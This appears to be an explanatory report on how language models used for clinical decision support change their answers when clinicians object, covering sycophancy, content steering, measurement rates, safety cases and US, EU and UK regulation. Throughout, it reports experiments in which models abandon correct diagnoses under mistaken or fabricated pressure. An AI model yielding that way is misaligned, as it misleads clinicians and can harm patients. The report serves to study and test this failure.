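# Assuring language models for clinical decision support when people try to change their answers

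## Decision support, persuasion and the safety case

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations to inform a decision. Hospitals have had it for decades, mostly in forms whose output users cannot change by arguing. For instance, a prescribing system may have a rule that flags a drug dose when the patient's kidney function falls below a threshold. UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, still offers this kind of support. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, lists renal dosing, calculators and step-by-step pathways among the features that Norway's public hospitals are about to receive.

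An image classifier, such as a program that marks suspected cancers on mammograms, learns from training examples rather than following written rules. Like the dosing rule, though, it accepts one kind of input and returns one of a few possible outputs. A radiologist who disagrees with a mark can ignore it but cannot change it by typing objections.

A language model is an AI system that produces text from text, and here it suggests diagnoses, tests or treatments. Its input can include the patient's history, blood results, a colleague's note, a question or a complaint about the last answer. Any sentence in that input can shift the output, even if it reports nothing about the patient. The model's first answer and the doctor's reply also become input to the second answer. Accepting free text suits medicine, where much of the important information about a patient is recorded in free text. It also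 means that a person can change the recommendation by talking to the software, without any change in the patient's condition.

### Who uses these tools in late 2026

The best usage data concern OpenEvidence, an American service that answers clinicians' questions and cites the medical literature. A study in JAMA, described in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, followed about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used it. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries and diagnosis for 13.9%. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, the average active user submitted 39.5 queries a month by the end of the period, and about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned topics outside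 surgery. The surgeons' figure matters for safety because doctors asking outside their own field are probably less able to spot a wrong answer and more likely to bring a mistaken opinion to the exchange.

OpenEvidence supplied the study's data and employs three of its authors. The figures are American and likely to remain so, because the company withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom this year, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026). Use has kept growing since the study closed. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports more than 42 million queries in September.

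Other products are more closely tied to the patient's record. Elsevier announced in *Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI combines world-leading content and patient-specific information* (2026) that its tool, available at more than 1,200 hospital sites, can now draw on a patient's entire electronic record and compare treatment plans with published evidence. Doximity (2026), a network for US medical professionals, markets its Ask product as AI clinical decision support and reported in October that the suite containing it was available in more than 165 health systems. These counts don't show how many doctors use the products or how often.

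General-purpose developers have entered the same market. OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT free to verified US physicians, pharmacists, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. In November the company added agents that operate other software by clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes their use for referrals, discharge planning and insurers' authorization requests. In such a setting, a changed answer can lead to a changed order or form before anyone rereads it.

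The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* puts the share of US physicians using AI in their practices at 81% in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. This survey figure counts every use, including drafting notes. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* reports that 39% in the same survey used AI to summarize research and standards of care, which is closer to decision support.

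The specialized products OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI both use language models. Their makers do not publish the base models or the training methods, according to a Nature Medicine comparison cited in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Most persuasion experiments test named general-purpose models, so a company that sells a specialized product to a hospital has to show whether the results of these experiments also hold for its product.

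### Persuasion, sycophancy and fair correction

Persuasion here means any attempt, honest or not, by a person or a text to change the model's answer while the facts of the case stay the same. For example, a 58-year-old man has sudden tearing chest pain that spreads to his back, and his blood pressure differs between his arms. A model puts aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, at the top of its list of diagnoses. The doctor replies, "I disagree, this is reflux." If the model then moves reflux to the top, the persuasion has succeeded, and the patient may wait for a scan he needs immediately.

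Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. Persuasion is an act by someone else, and either can occur without the other. A model with no particular tendency to agree might still give up a correct answer because a fabricated rationale (the clinical reasoning offered in support of an opinion) seems medically sound. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) call sycophancy progressive when the model yields towards a right answer and regressive when it yields towards a wrong one.

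Clinicians can also influence a model's answer without asking it to agree. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, use the term content steering for cases where a clinician's diagnoses or proposed tests appear in the model's list more often than they would have if the model had worked alone. The doctor then sees what looks like an independent second opinion but is partly their own. Content steering is much harder to notice than open agreement, and Lopez and colleagues observed it even though they had told the models to do their own analysis.

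The usual explanation for sycophancy is training. Developers first train a model to predict very large amounts of text. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind people prefer, often using a second model trained to predict those preferences. The ratings measure approval, which is only a proxy for correctness. A rater who believes something false will tend to mark down an answer that contradicts it, and a rater who can't check a claim may favor the more agreeable wording. If raters score agreement even slightly higher than equally accurate disagreement, many rounds of adjustment will strengthen the model's tendency to agree. Raters who know the right answer weaken this pressure, though they may not remove it. This explains a general tendency, but not each changed answer. Models may also have learned from ordinary human writing that the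 junior person usually concedes when a senior doctor says "you are wrong".

A model is sometimes right to change its answer. If a CT scan of the man's aorta comes back normal, the model should move dissection down its list, because the scan is new evidence. It should also revise its answer when a doctor points to a result in the record that it had overlooked. That result is not new, but the correction is valid because the model should have used it already. A safe tool should resist objections that contain neither a new fact nor a sound reason.

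When an experienced physician disagrees with the tool, even without giving a reason, that is some evidence that the text leaves something out, because the physician has seen the patient and the tool has only the text. A tool that gave the disagreement no weight would be ignoring information. How much weight it deserves depends on how reliable the physician is on such cases, and repeating it does not add to that weight.

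Experimenters mostly avoid the difficulty by using written cases with a known answer. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions, kept each patient case fixed and varied who objected and how. The written case is meant to contain enough information to settle the answer, so giving up a correct answer counts as an error. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the objection. This report uses "persuasion test" to mean an experiment that holds the case fixed and varies who objects, what they say and how often. On a ward, the written record is rarely complete, so a model should probably defer to objections some of the time.

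### Counting changed answers

Two rates describe how a model behaves under persuasion. The correct-to-wrong rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after persuasion. The wrong-to-correct rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct after valid correction. Some papers report one minus the correct-to-wrong rate as resilience, and some call the wrong-to-correct rate corrigibility.

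Suppose a model answers ten cases and gets seven right. A doctor then argues for a wrong diagnosis in each of those seven, and the model switches to it in two. Its correct-to-wrong rate is 2/7, or 29%, and its resilience is 71%. In the other three cases, a doctor offers the right diagnosis with a sound reason, and the model accepts it in two, so its wrong-to-correct rate is 2/3, or 67%.

Neither rate is very informative alone. A model that never changes its answer has a correct-to-wrong rate of 0%, which is ideal, but its wrong-to-correct rate is also 0%, so doctors cannot correct its mistakes. Both rates are 100% for a model that always gives way. Pooling them hides whether the model's changes were errors or corrections. Zhu and colleagues report a persuasion rate, which is how often the model switches to the clinician's answer when the two initially differ. In the ten-case example, it is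 four in ten. A model that abandoned four correct answers and accepted no valid corrections would have the same persuasion rate but be far more dangerous.

Denominators need checking as well. Fanous and colleagues report progressive and regressive sycophancy as shares of all cases. In the example, both would be 20%, although 67% of initially wrong answers became correct and 29% of initially correct answers became wrong. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with a correct-to-wrong rate, which counts only cases that were initially answered correctly.

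What the two rates do to accuracy depends on how often each kind of objection comes up. Write *a* for the model's initial accuracy, *c* for the correct-to-wrong rate and *r* for the wrong-to-correct rate. Let *m* be the share of initially correct answers that meet a mistaken objection, and *v* the share of initially wrong answers that meet a valid correction. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *v* × *r* − *a* × *m* × *c*

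In the ten-case example this comes to 0.2*v* − 0.2*m*, so the conversation helps on balance only if valid corrections reach the wrong answers more often than mistaken objections reach the right ones. If initial accuracy rises to 90% and the wrong-to-correct and correct-to-wrong rates stay the same, the expression becomes roughly 0.07*v* − 0.26*m*, and *v* must be almost four times *m* to break even. A more accurate model has more correct answers to lose, so an upgrade that improves accuracy but not the correct-to-wrong rate can make persuasion more harmful.

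Both rates apply only when the model gave a first answer before anyone objected. Often the text already contains the opinion, so the tester has to run the case twice, with and without it, and compare the answers. Lopez and colleagues measured steering this way, using the model's answer to the case alone as the baseline.

### A running example and its safety case

Later sections return to this hypothetical example. An emergency department installs a language model that reads the doctor's note and returns a list of possible diagnoses with suggested next steps. The doctor can reply and ask it to reconsider. The tool handles 10,000 consultations a month. Doctors write the note before they open the tool, so the model's only description of a patient may already include the doctor's opinion, as in "58M, chest pain, likely reflux."

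In an invented example, the tool would put the right diagnosis first in 8,000 of the 10,000 consultations if the notes contained no opinions. Of those 8,000 notes, 800 contain a mistaken opinion. With a correct-to-wrong rate of 10%, 80 patients a month lose a correct suggestion. In the 2,000 consultations where the tool starts out wrong, the doctor offers a valid correction in 1,000 and the tool accepts 600. Suppose the developer then makes the model less likely to change its answers, which halves the correct-to-wrong rate to 5% and lowers the wrong-to-correct rate from 60% to 50%. Each month, 40 more patients would keep a correct suggestion, but 100 more would be left with a wrong one.

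That trade is not necessarily a bad one. A doctor who offers a valid correction already has the right diagnosis, so the tool's failure to accept it does harm mainly if it leads the doctor to abandon that diagnosis or if wrong next steps reach someone else. If the tool instead adopts a doctor's mistaken opinion, the only source of the right diagnosis may be lost. Each kind of failure needs its own limit and an assessment of how much harm it does.

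A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The form comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where an operator has to explain why a plant is safe as well as hand over test results. For the emergency tool, the top-level claim might be that the tool is acceptably safe for suggesting diagnoses and next steps to emergency doctors treating adults in this hospital. The use stated in the claim should match the intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the product is for, who uses it and on which patients.

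The argument divides the top claim into four smaller claims that somebody can check. The first is that an opinion in the note displaces a correct diagnosis at a rate no higher than an agreed limit. The second is that the tool accepts valid corrections at or above an agreed minimum rate. A persuasion test provides the evidence for both. The third is that doctors catch enough of the remaining errors despite automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The evidence for this claim comes from a study of doctors working with the tool. The fourth is that the hospital would notice if any of this changed after a software update, and the evidence for it comes from monitoring records.

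A safety case can use sound evidence and still make a weak argument. Suppose the maker shows a correct-to-wrong rate of 3% on several hundred exam-style questions. The measurement may be flawless, but the claim is about hurried notes full of abbreviations, written by doctors who have already formed a view. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap across the field in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reporting that physicians ask AI tools millions of clinical questions each week while evaluators still test those tools mostly on hypothetical or exam-style ones. A reviewer of the emergency tool's safety case should ask the maker why the rate would still be 3% on the department's own notes. If the maker has no answer, the first claim is not yet supported.

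## Defining the use and finding which rules apply

Regulators classify software by its intended use, so the maker of the emergency tool should settle the wording of the safety case's top claim before planning any tests. Changing that wording can take the product out of device regulation in the United States, but in the European Union it usually affects only how strictly the rules apply.

A maker cannot avoid stricter rules through wording alone. US regulations define intended use by the maker's objective intent, which regulators can infer from the label, advertising, the product's design and the way the company sells it. The EU definition also covers promotional material. If the label restricts the tool to non-urgent use but the sales team demonstrates it in emergency departments, the demonstrations are evidence of a different intended use.

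### The US exemption

Congress took some decision support out of device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, explains how it reads the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance dates from January 29 and makes a minor correction to a version issued on January 6. It does not bind companies, which may take another approach if they satisfy the statute. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

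- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern such as an ECG waveform.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as practice guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

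The emergency tool reads text, which keeps it within the two conditions about data. The FDA counts a single blood result or a radiologist's written report as medical information. If the maker added a feature that interpreted the ECG trace itself, that feature would be a device regardless of its label.

The condition about recommendations covers lists of options, including prioritized lists, but not a specific diagnosis or a directive. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. One of the agency's examples closely resembles the emergency tool. The software in that example suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may name just one when the alternatives are highly improbable.

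Persuasion could push a product outside that allowance. Suppose the doctor with the chest-pain patient keeps insisting on reflux until the tool drops dissection and names reflux alone. Dissection is still a real possibility, so the tool's output no longer fits the FDA's example, even though the product's label hasn't changed. A maker who relies on the allowance needs to know how the tool responds after several objections as well as in its first reply.

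Urgency is a bigger obstacle for the emergency tool. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent-review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. Several paired examples show how a few words change a product's status. Software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the allowance, but the agency intends to regulate software as a device if it uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours. The agency also treats a tool that picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain more leniently than one for acute back pain after an injury.

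The agency's list of regulated devices also includes software that uses ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The emergency tool does similar work on chest pain, for doctors who must act quickly. Given how the safety case words its purpose, the tool is very probably a device in the United States.

### What independent review requires

For software without an urgent use, the FDA recommends that the maker state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The FDA also recommends that the output show the patient information that matters to the recommendation and warn of gaps, such as a missing test result. It applies these recommendations to proprietary and complex software too, which is awkward for closed products like OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert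 AI. Citations to the literature supply part of the basis for an answer, but they do not explain why the model ranked reflux above dissection.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it fails the independent-review condition, partly because the professional gets no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendation. The same reasoning arguably applies to content steering. If the words "likely reflux" in the note moved reflux up the list and the output does not disclose this, the doctor cannot review an important part of the basis for the ranking.

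The FDA does not draw that conclusion itself. Its decision support guidance includes no test of behavior under persuasion and mentions AI only once, in a list of methods that a label might describe. Still, a maker claiming the exemption would have a better argument if it ran each case with and without the doctor's opinion, as Lopez and colleagues did, and disclosed the difference. The maker could also have the tool flag any opinion in the note.

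The legal condition concerns what the maker intends the software to enable. The FDA adds that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their design achieves this, but finding out whether busy clinicians then carry out the review requires evidence from practice.

### General-purpose chatbots

Whether device law applies to a product depends on its function and purpose, whatever model it uses. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, quotes the agency's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". A chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims is therefore normally outside device regulation, even if a doctor pastes the chest-pain note into it. Once a developer markets a version to clinicians for help with diagnosis, that version has a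 medical purpose, and its regulatory status depends on the four conditions.

The exemption does not cover recommendations to patients or caregivers, which the FDA treats as device functions, though other FDA policies relax enforcement for some low-risk products of this kind. The agency has said little about where general-purpose tools fit. The chair of a November 2025 meeting on generative AI for mental health said the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). In August 2026 the agency again left open which generative AI functions count as devices, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

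A hospital that lets its emergency doctors use a general chatbot may therefore have no regulator's assessment to rely on and would then have to build the whole safety case itself.

### How the FDA might test language models

Regulated products built on language models are still rare. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared one called UpDoc in December 2025, through the route for devices comparable to one already on the market. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, wrote after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two may differ on what counts as regulated use, because Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The protocol determines the recommendation, which limits what a user can change by arguing, but a user might still persuade the model to pass the protocol a wrong fact.

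FDA's fullest account of how it might evaluate such products is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026. According to its web page, the paper is not draft or final guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency expects in future applications. Makers therefore can't cite it as a standard they have met.

In the paper, the FDA sorts functions by how independently they act and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Functions that score high on both would need more evidence. The agency would test the finished product, as configured for real use, and not just the underlying model. This matters because a developer's instructions to the model, or a feature that retrieves medical literature, could affect how easily people can persuade the model to change its answer.

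The FDA also raises the possibility that a conversation begins with general information and ends by directing someone to act. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes this as a matter of assessing risk over the course of realistic conversations. Such an assessment could show whether the emergency tool still lists several possibilities after a doctor demands a single answer.

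Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA suggests testing before clinical use, with the choice depending on the product's purpose and risk. Several of them come close to a persuasion test:

- **Staying within scope.** Testers would try adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift away from the permitted task. Refusing too much would also count as a failure.
- **Recognizing danger.** Testers would check whether the device escalates urgent cases in time and resists reassuring people too much.
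- **Gathering information.** The checks include how complete the list of diagnoses is and whether the device settles on one too early.
- **Robustness.** Testers would repeat runs, reword inputs, change their order and hold long conversations.

A tool could satisfy all ten elements, as Innolitics summarizes them, and still be easy to persuade. Emotional manipulation appears under scope, where the concern is that the device starts doing something it shouldn't. A doctor who wrongly says "I disagree, this is reflux" keeps the tool within its permitted job but pushes it toward a wrong answer. Rewording an input tests whether the answer stays the same when the phrasing changes, but a mistaken opinion changes the content as well. None of the elements measures whether the device accepts a valid correction. A maker could choose to include both the correct-to-wrong and the wrong-to-correct rate under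 robustness.

Formal rules may take some time. The comment period closed on October 19, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health center, told the news outlet STAT that the goal is formal policy guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed years later.

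### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under the regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. In its 2017 *Snitem* judgment, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of exempt functions. EU device law doesn't normally cover a tool that only searches a medical library, but it does cover one that interprets a particular patient's symptoms.

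Rule 11 of the Regulation sets the class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A missed aortic dissection can kill, so the emergency tool would probably be in class III. An independent organization called a notified body must assess products in all three of these classes.

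The Regulation also requires makers to ensure that software performs repeatably and reliably for its intended use, and to control risks from foreseeable misuse and user error. A doctor typing a mistaken opinion is easily foreseeable, so a notified body could reasonably ask for evidence of how the software handles it, although the Regulation does not prescribe a persuasion test.

The AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include medical devices that need a notified body, as decision support usually does under Rule 11. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Of the binding rules in the three regimes, this comes closest to covering persuasion, but it is a general duty with no specified test or limit. Article 15 separately covers attacks by unauthorized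 third parties, a description that fits someone who plants a false line in a record better than it fits the treating doctor.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay alert to automation bias and can disregard or reverse its output. A doctor can always ignore a suggestion of reflux, so a tool that never accepts a correction could still comply. The article protects the doctor's decision but does not address the tool's wrong-to-correct rate.

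As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028 at the latest for products such as medical devices. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Preparing for the 2027 date is the cautious choice, and makers can find the binding date in the current consolidated text.

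### United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU Regulation. In 2023 the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), took a position on language models much like the FDA's. It said that a general-purpose model without medical claims is unlikely to be a device, but one that a developer builds or adapts for a medical purpose probably is.

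The 2002 rules are more lenient than Rule 11. Software that allows direct diagnosis can fall into class IIa, but much other decision support falls into class I, where the maker declares conformity without an outside assessment. Neither class requires a test of whether people can persuade a model to change its answers.

In the English National Health Service (NHS), two clinical safety standards apply in addition to medical device law. DCB0129 applies to the maker of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organization that deploys it, and both cover software that is also a medical device. Each organization must keep a hazard log, appoint a suitably qualified clinician as clinical safety officer and produce a clinical safety case report. NHS England has been reviewing the standards, so suppliers should confirm which versions are in force.

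This is close to the safety case for the emergency tool, and it divides the work sensibly, since the maker can measure how often the model abandons a correct diagnosis and the hospital knows how often its doctors write an opinion into the note. Neither standard requires hazard logs to include persuasion, so it is tested only if someone thinks of it. A clinical safety officer could add "tool drops a correct diagnosis after a doctor disagrees" to the log, and the organization would have to assess that risk and justify accepting or reducing it.

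### The same model with two purposes

Suppose the maker could offer the same model, with the same settings, under either of two descriptions. The emergency wording is "suggests likely diagnoses and immediate next steps to emergency doctors assessing adults with acute symptoms". The clinic wording is "lists diagnoses for doctors to consider, with the supporting evidence, when planning non-urgent care for adult outpatients".

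| Regime | Emergency wording | Clinic wording |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Device, because urgent use rules out independent review | Can be exempt if it meets all four conditions |
| European Union | Device, probably class III, and high-risk under the AI Act | Device, class IIa or higher, and high-risk under the AI Act |
| Great Britain | Device, possibly class IIa | Device, possibly class I |
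| NHS in England | DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply | DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply |
| Named persuasion test | None | None |

The American maker has the most to gain from the clinic wording, which could exempt it from FDA review entirely. Some relaxation of review is reasonable, since an outpatient doctor has more time to check the list and fewer patients will die of a short delay. But the model is no harder to persuade in a clinic. Mistaken opinions may also be just as common there, because referral letters often already contain a diagnosis, such as "please see this man with reflux". A reviewer should ask for the correct-to-wrong rate under both wordings, and ask the maker of the clinic version what stops emergency doctors from using it.

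### The dispute over stricter rules

The FDA has favored lighter regulation this year. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the agency's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute and held back useful software. Commissioner Makary presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

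Industry groups mostly want the FDA to use its existing powers. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, holds this view. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea of grading functions by independence and consequence. The Chamber wants exempt software kept out of the scheme and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

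On the other side, the American College of Radiology told the FDA that it needs to update its pathways for generative AI, as Al-Faruque also reports. MedTech Dive reports that patients who responded to an FDA request for feedback on AI devices wanted stronger reporting once products are in use, while device companies opposed universal monitoring requirements. The agency may lack the power to make some of the larger changes. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) concludes that the approach in the August paper would almost certainly need new legislation.

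Much of the argument is about when companies should provide evidence. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of the product on one group of patients, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to these companies, but it makes a good point that the software changes after the study.

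Monitoring after launch is a poor substitute for testing persuasion before launch. A doctor who has persuaded the tool to drop dissection from its list of diagnoses has no reason to report a fault. Monitoring would find the error only if an independent clinician reviewed the case or someone compared the tool's list with the final diagnosis. A persuasion test on written cases needs no patients and costs far less than a clinical study, so the main objection to requiring evidence before launch hardly applies to it.

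The US exemption has a related weakness, because it assumes that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation can spot a bad one. That is plausible when the tool's mistake conflicts with what the clinician believes, but much less so when the clinician's own mistaken belief produced the recommendation, because it will look right to them. This is a good reason to require persuasion results even from exempt products. No US rule currently requires them, but a hospital can make them a condition of purchase.

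## Checking what a clinician's opinion does to the answer

A hospital that makes persuasion results a condition of purchase needs to know what a good or bad result looks like. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies. Zhu and colleagues gave models short exam-style cases and changed one feature of the clinician's message at a time. Lopez and colleagues used long, difficult cases and let the models write their own lists of diagnoses. Both tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A clinician's wrong opinion overturned 1.2% of GPT-4o's right answers in one of Zhu's experiments and 97.0% in one of Lopez's. Much of what a reviewer can learn from these studies comes from the reasons for this gap.

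### One doctor, one line of opinion

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 questions from MedBullets, a collection about as hard as the later stages of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers five answers. The team instructed the models to act as a decision support system and rely on the clinical evidence. With no opinion in the prompt, the models got 71.4%, 75.0% and 80.8% of the questions right, respectively.

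In the simplest experiments, the model received the case and one sentence saying, for example, that a resident had diagnosed the patient and chosen option B. Only the description of the clinician varied. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's answer in 2.0% of disagreements with a medical student, 5.4% with an attending physician and 12.8% with a specialist in the field. Claude Sonnet 5 switched in 3.5% of disagreements with a student and 14.4% with a specialist. Qwen3.7-plus reacted less, and its highest rate was 6.3%, with an attending physician.

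In most of these disagreements the model is right and the clinician is wrong, because each question has four wrong options and one right one. The persuasion rate in this experiment is therefore close to the rate at which models change right answers to wrong ones, and it is a poor measure of how readily they accept correction. The effect on accuracy is more informative. A specialist's wrong answer lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for GPT-4o, 5.9 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4.1 for Qwen3.7-plus. A specialist's right answer raised it by 10.1, 8.8 and 5.2 points.

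When a medical student gave the right answer, accuracy fell by 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 5. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly rate their own ability above that of junior clinicians. They may be right, but 3.2 points is only ten questions out of 308, and the tables give no confidence intervals.

Country and hospital had smaller effects. GPT-4o switched to a US physician's answer in 6.4% of disagreements and to a Cameroonian physician's in 4.3%. Qwen3.7-plus did so in 6.2% and 3.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 varied less, though US physicians had the most influence on it too. GPT-4o switched to the answer of a physician at a prestigious academic center in 6.6% of disagreements, compared with 2.8% for a physician at a rural community hospital. The team also varied personal details such as age, gender and race for GPT-4o only, with mostly small and irregular results.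 Differences of this size would change few answers on a ward, but they raise a question of fairness. A right answer from the rural physician lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.6 points, while the same answer from the academic physician raised it by 3.2. A tool that behaved this way would serve rural patients slightly worse even when their doctor was right.

The physician's claimed track record had a much larger effect. Before each case, the prompt described nine earlier cases in which the physician had been right zero, three, six or nine times and the model had been right in the rest. The model had not actually been given those cases. When the prompt described the physician as right all nine times, GPT-4o gave up 12.0% of its correct answers, Claude Sonnet 5 11.1% and Qwen3.7-plus 4.8%. When the prompt included no track record, the rates were 3.1%, 1.6% and 3.1%.

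This result is less alarming than it looks because the prompt with the perfect physician also told the model that its own diagnosis had been wrong nine times out of nine. Anyone who believed that record ought to defer. The same physician's opinion corrected 59.1% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 69.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's, so the models deferred far more often when deferring was correct. The danger is that a user can type in such a record and the tool cannot check it.

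### Several doctors, a committee and a guideline

In another set of experiments, the model answered first and then received a second message. This message either named a wrong alternative or stated only that one physician, three physicians or the hospital's review committee disagreed. The table shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer after each kind of message.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
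|---|---|---|---|
| One physician disagrees, no alternative named | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians disagree, no alternative named | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Review committee disagrees, no alternative named | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| One physician names a wrong answer | 1.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Three physicians name a wrong answer | 22.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Review committee names a wrong answer | 24.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

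Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate of the three models, but it was also the one that three physicians swayed most. Measuring accuracy on the questions alone would not have revealed this.

Some of the increase from one physician to three is reasonable. Suppose a model and three doctors are each right on 75% of such questions, the doctors work independently, and their mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. If all three doctors reject the model's answer, the chance that it is right drops from 75% to about 5%, so a model that kept its answer would usually be wrong. Real colleagues discuss their patients and miss some of the same things, so their agreement deserves less weight.

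Zhu and colleagues ran the group experiment only on initially correct answers, so every change counted as an error. The experiment therefore can't show whether three doctors would have corrected wrong answers even more often. A reviewer would need the same experiment on initially wrong answers to tell whether Claude Sonnet 5's 39.8% reflects sensible deference or weakness.

When the message included one more sentence, claiming that the current clinical practice guideline supported the model's original diagnosis, the correct-to-wrong rate fell to between 0% and 1.3% for all three models, regardless of who objected. No model looked up the guideline, and the prompt did not quote it.

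This defense looks easy to add, but the experiment tested it only where the original diagnosis was right. The same sentence might protect a wrong diagnosis just as well, or a doctor might claim guideline support for the wrong alternative. If the doctor in the emergency department writes "guidelines support reflux here", the tool has the same basis for accepting the claim as the models had in the experiment.

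### Reasons, sound and fabricated

Doctors who disagree with a tool often explain why. To test the effect of an explanation, Zhu and colleagues let GPT-4o answer a question, then told it that it was wrong and named another option. In some trials, they also gave a rationale for that option. For wrong options, they got the rationale by telling GPT-4o that the option was correct and asking it for a detailed justification. For right options, they used the explanation that came with the question.

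| Clinician's message to GPT-4o | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Answer and professional authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| Answer and rationale | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Answer, authority and rationale | 38.7% | 97.8% |

The rates come from 864 trials on 216 right answers (four wrong options for each) and from 92 wrong answers. A rationale influenced the answers far more than the speaker's title did. In a related comparison, 58.0% of wrong answers were corrected when a medical student gave a valid rationale, compared with 36.4% when a specialist gave an opinion without one.

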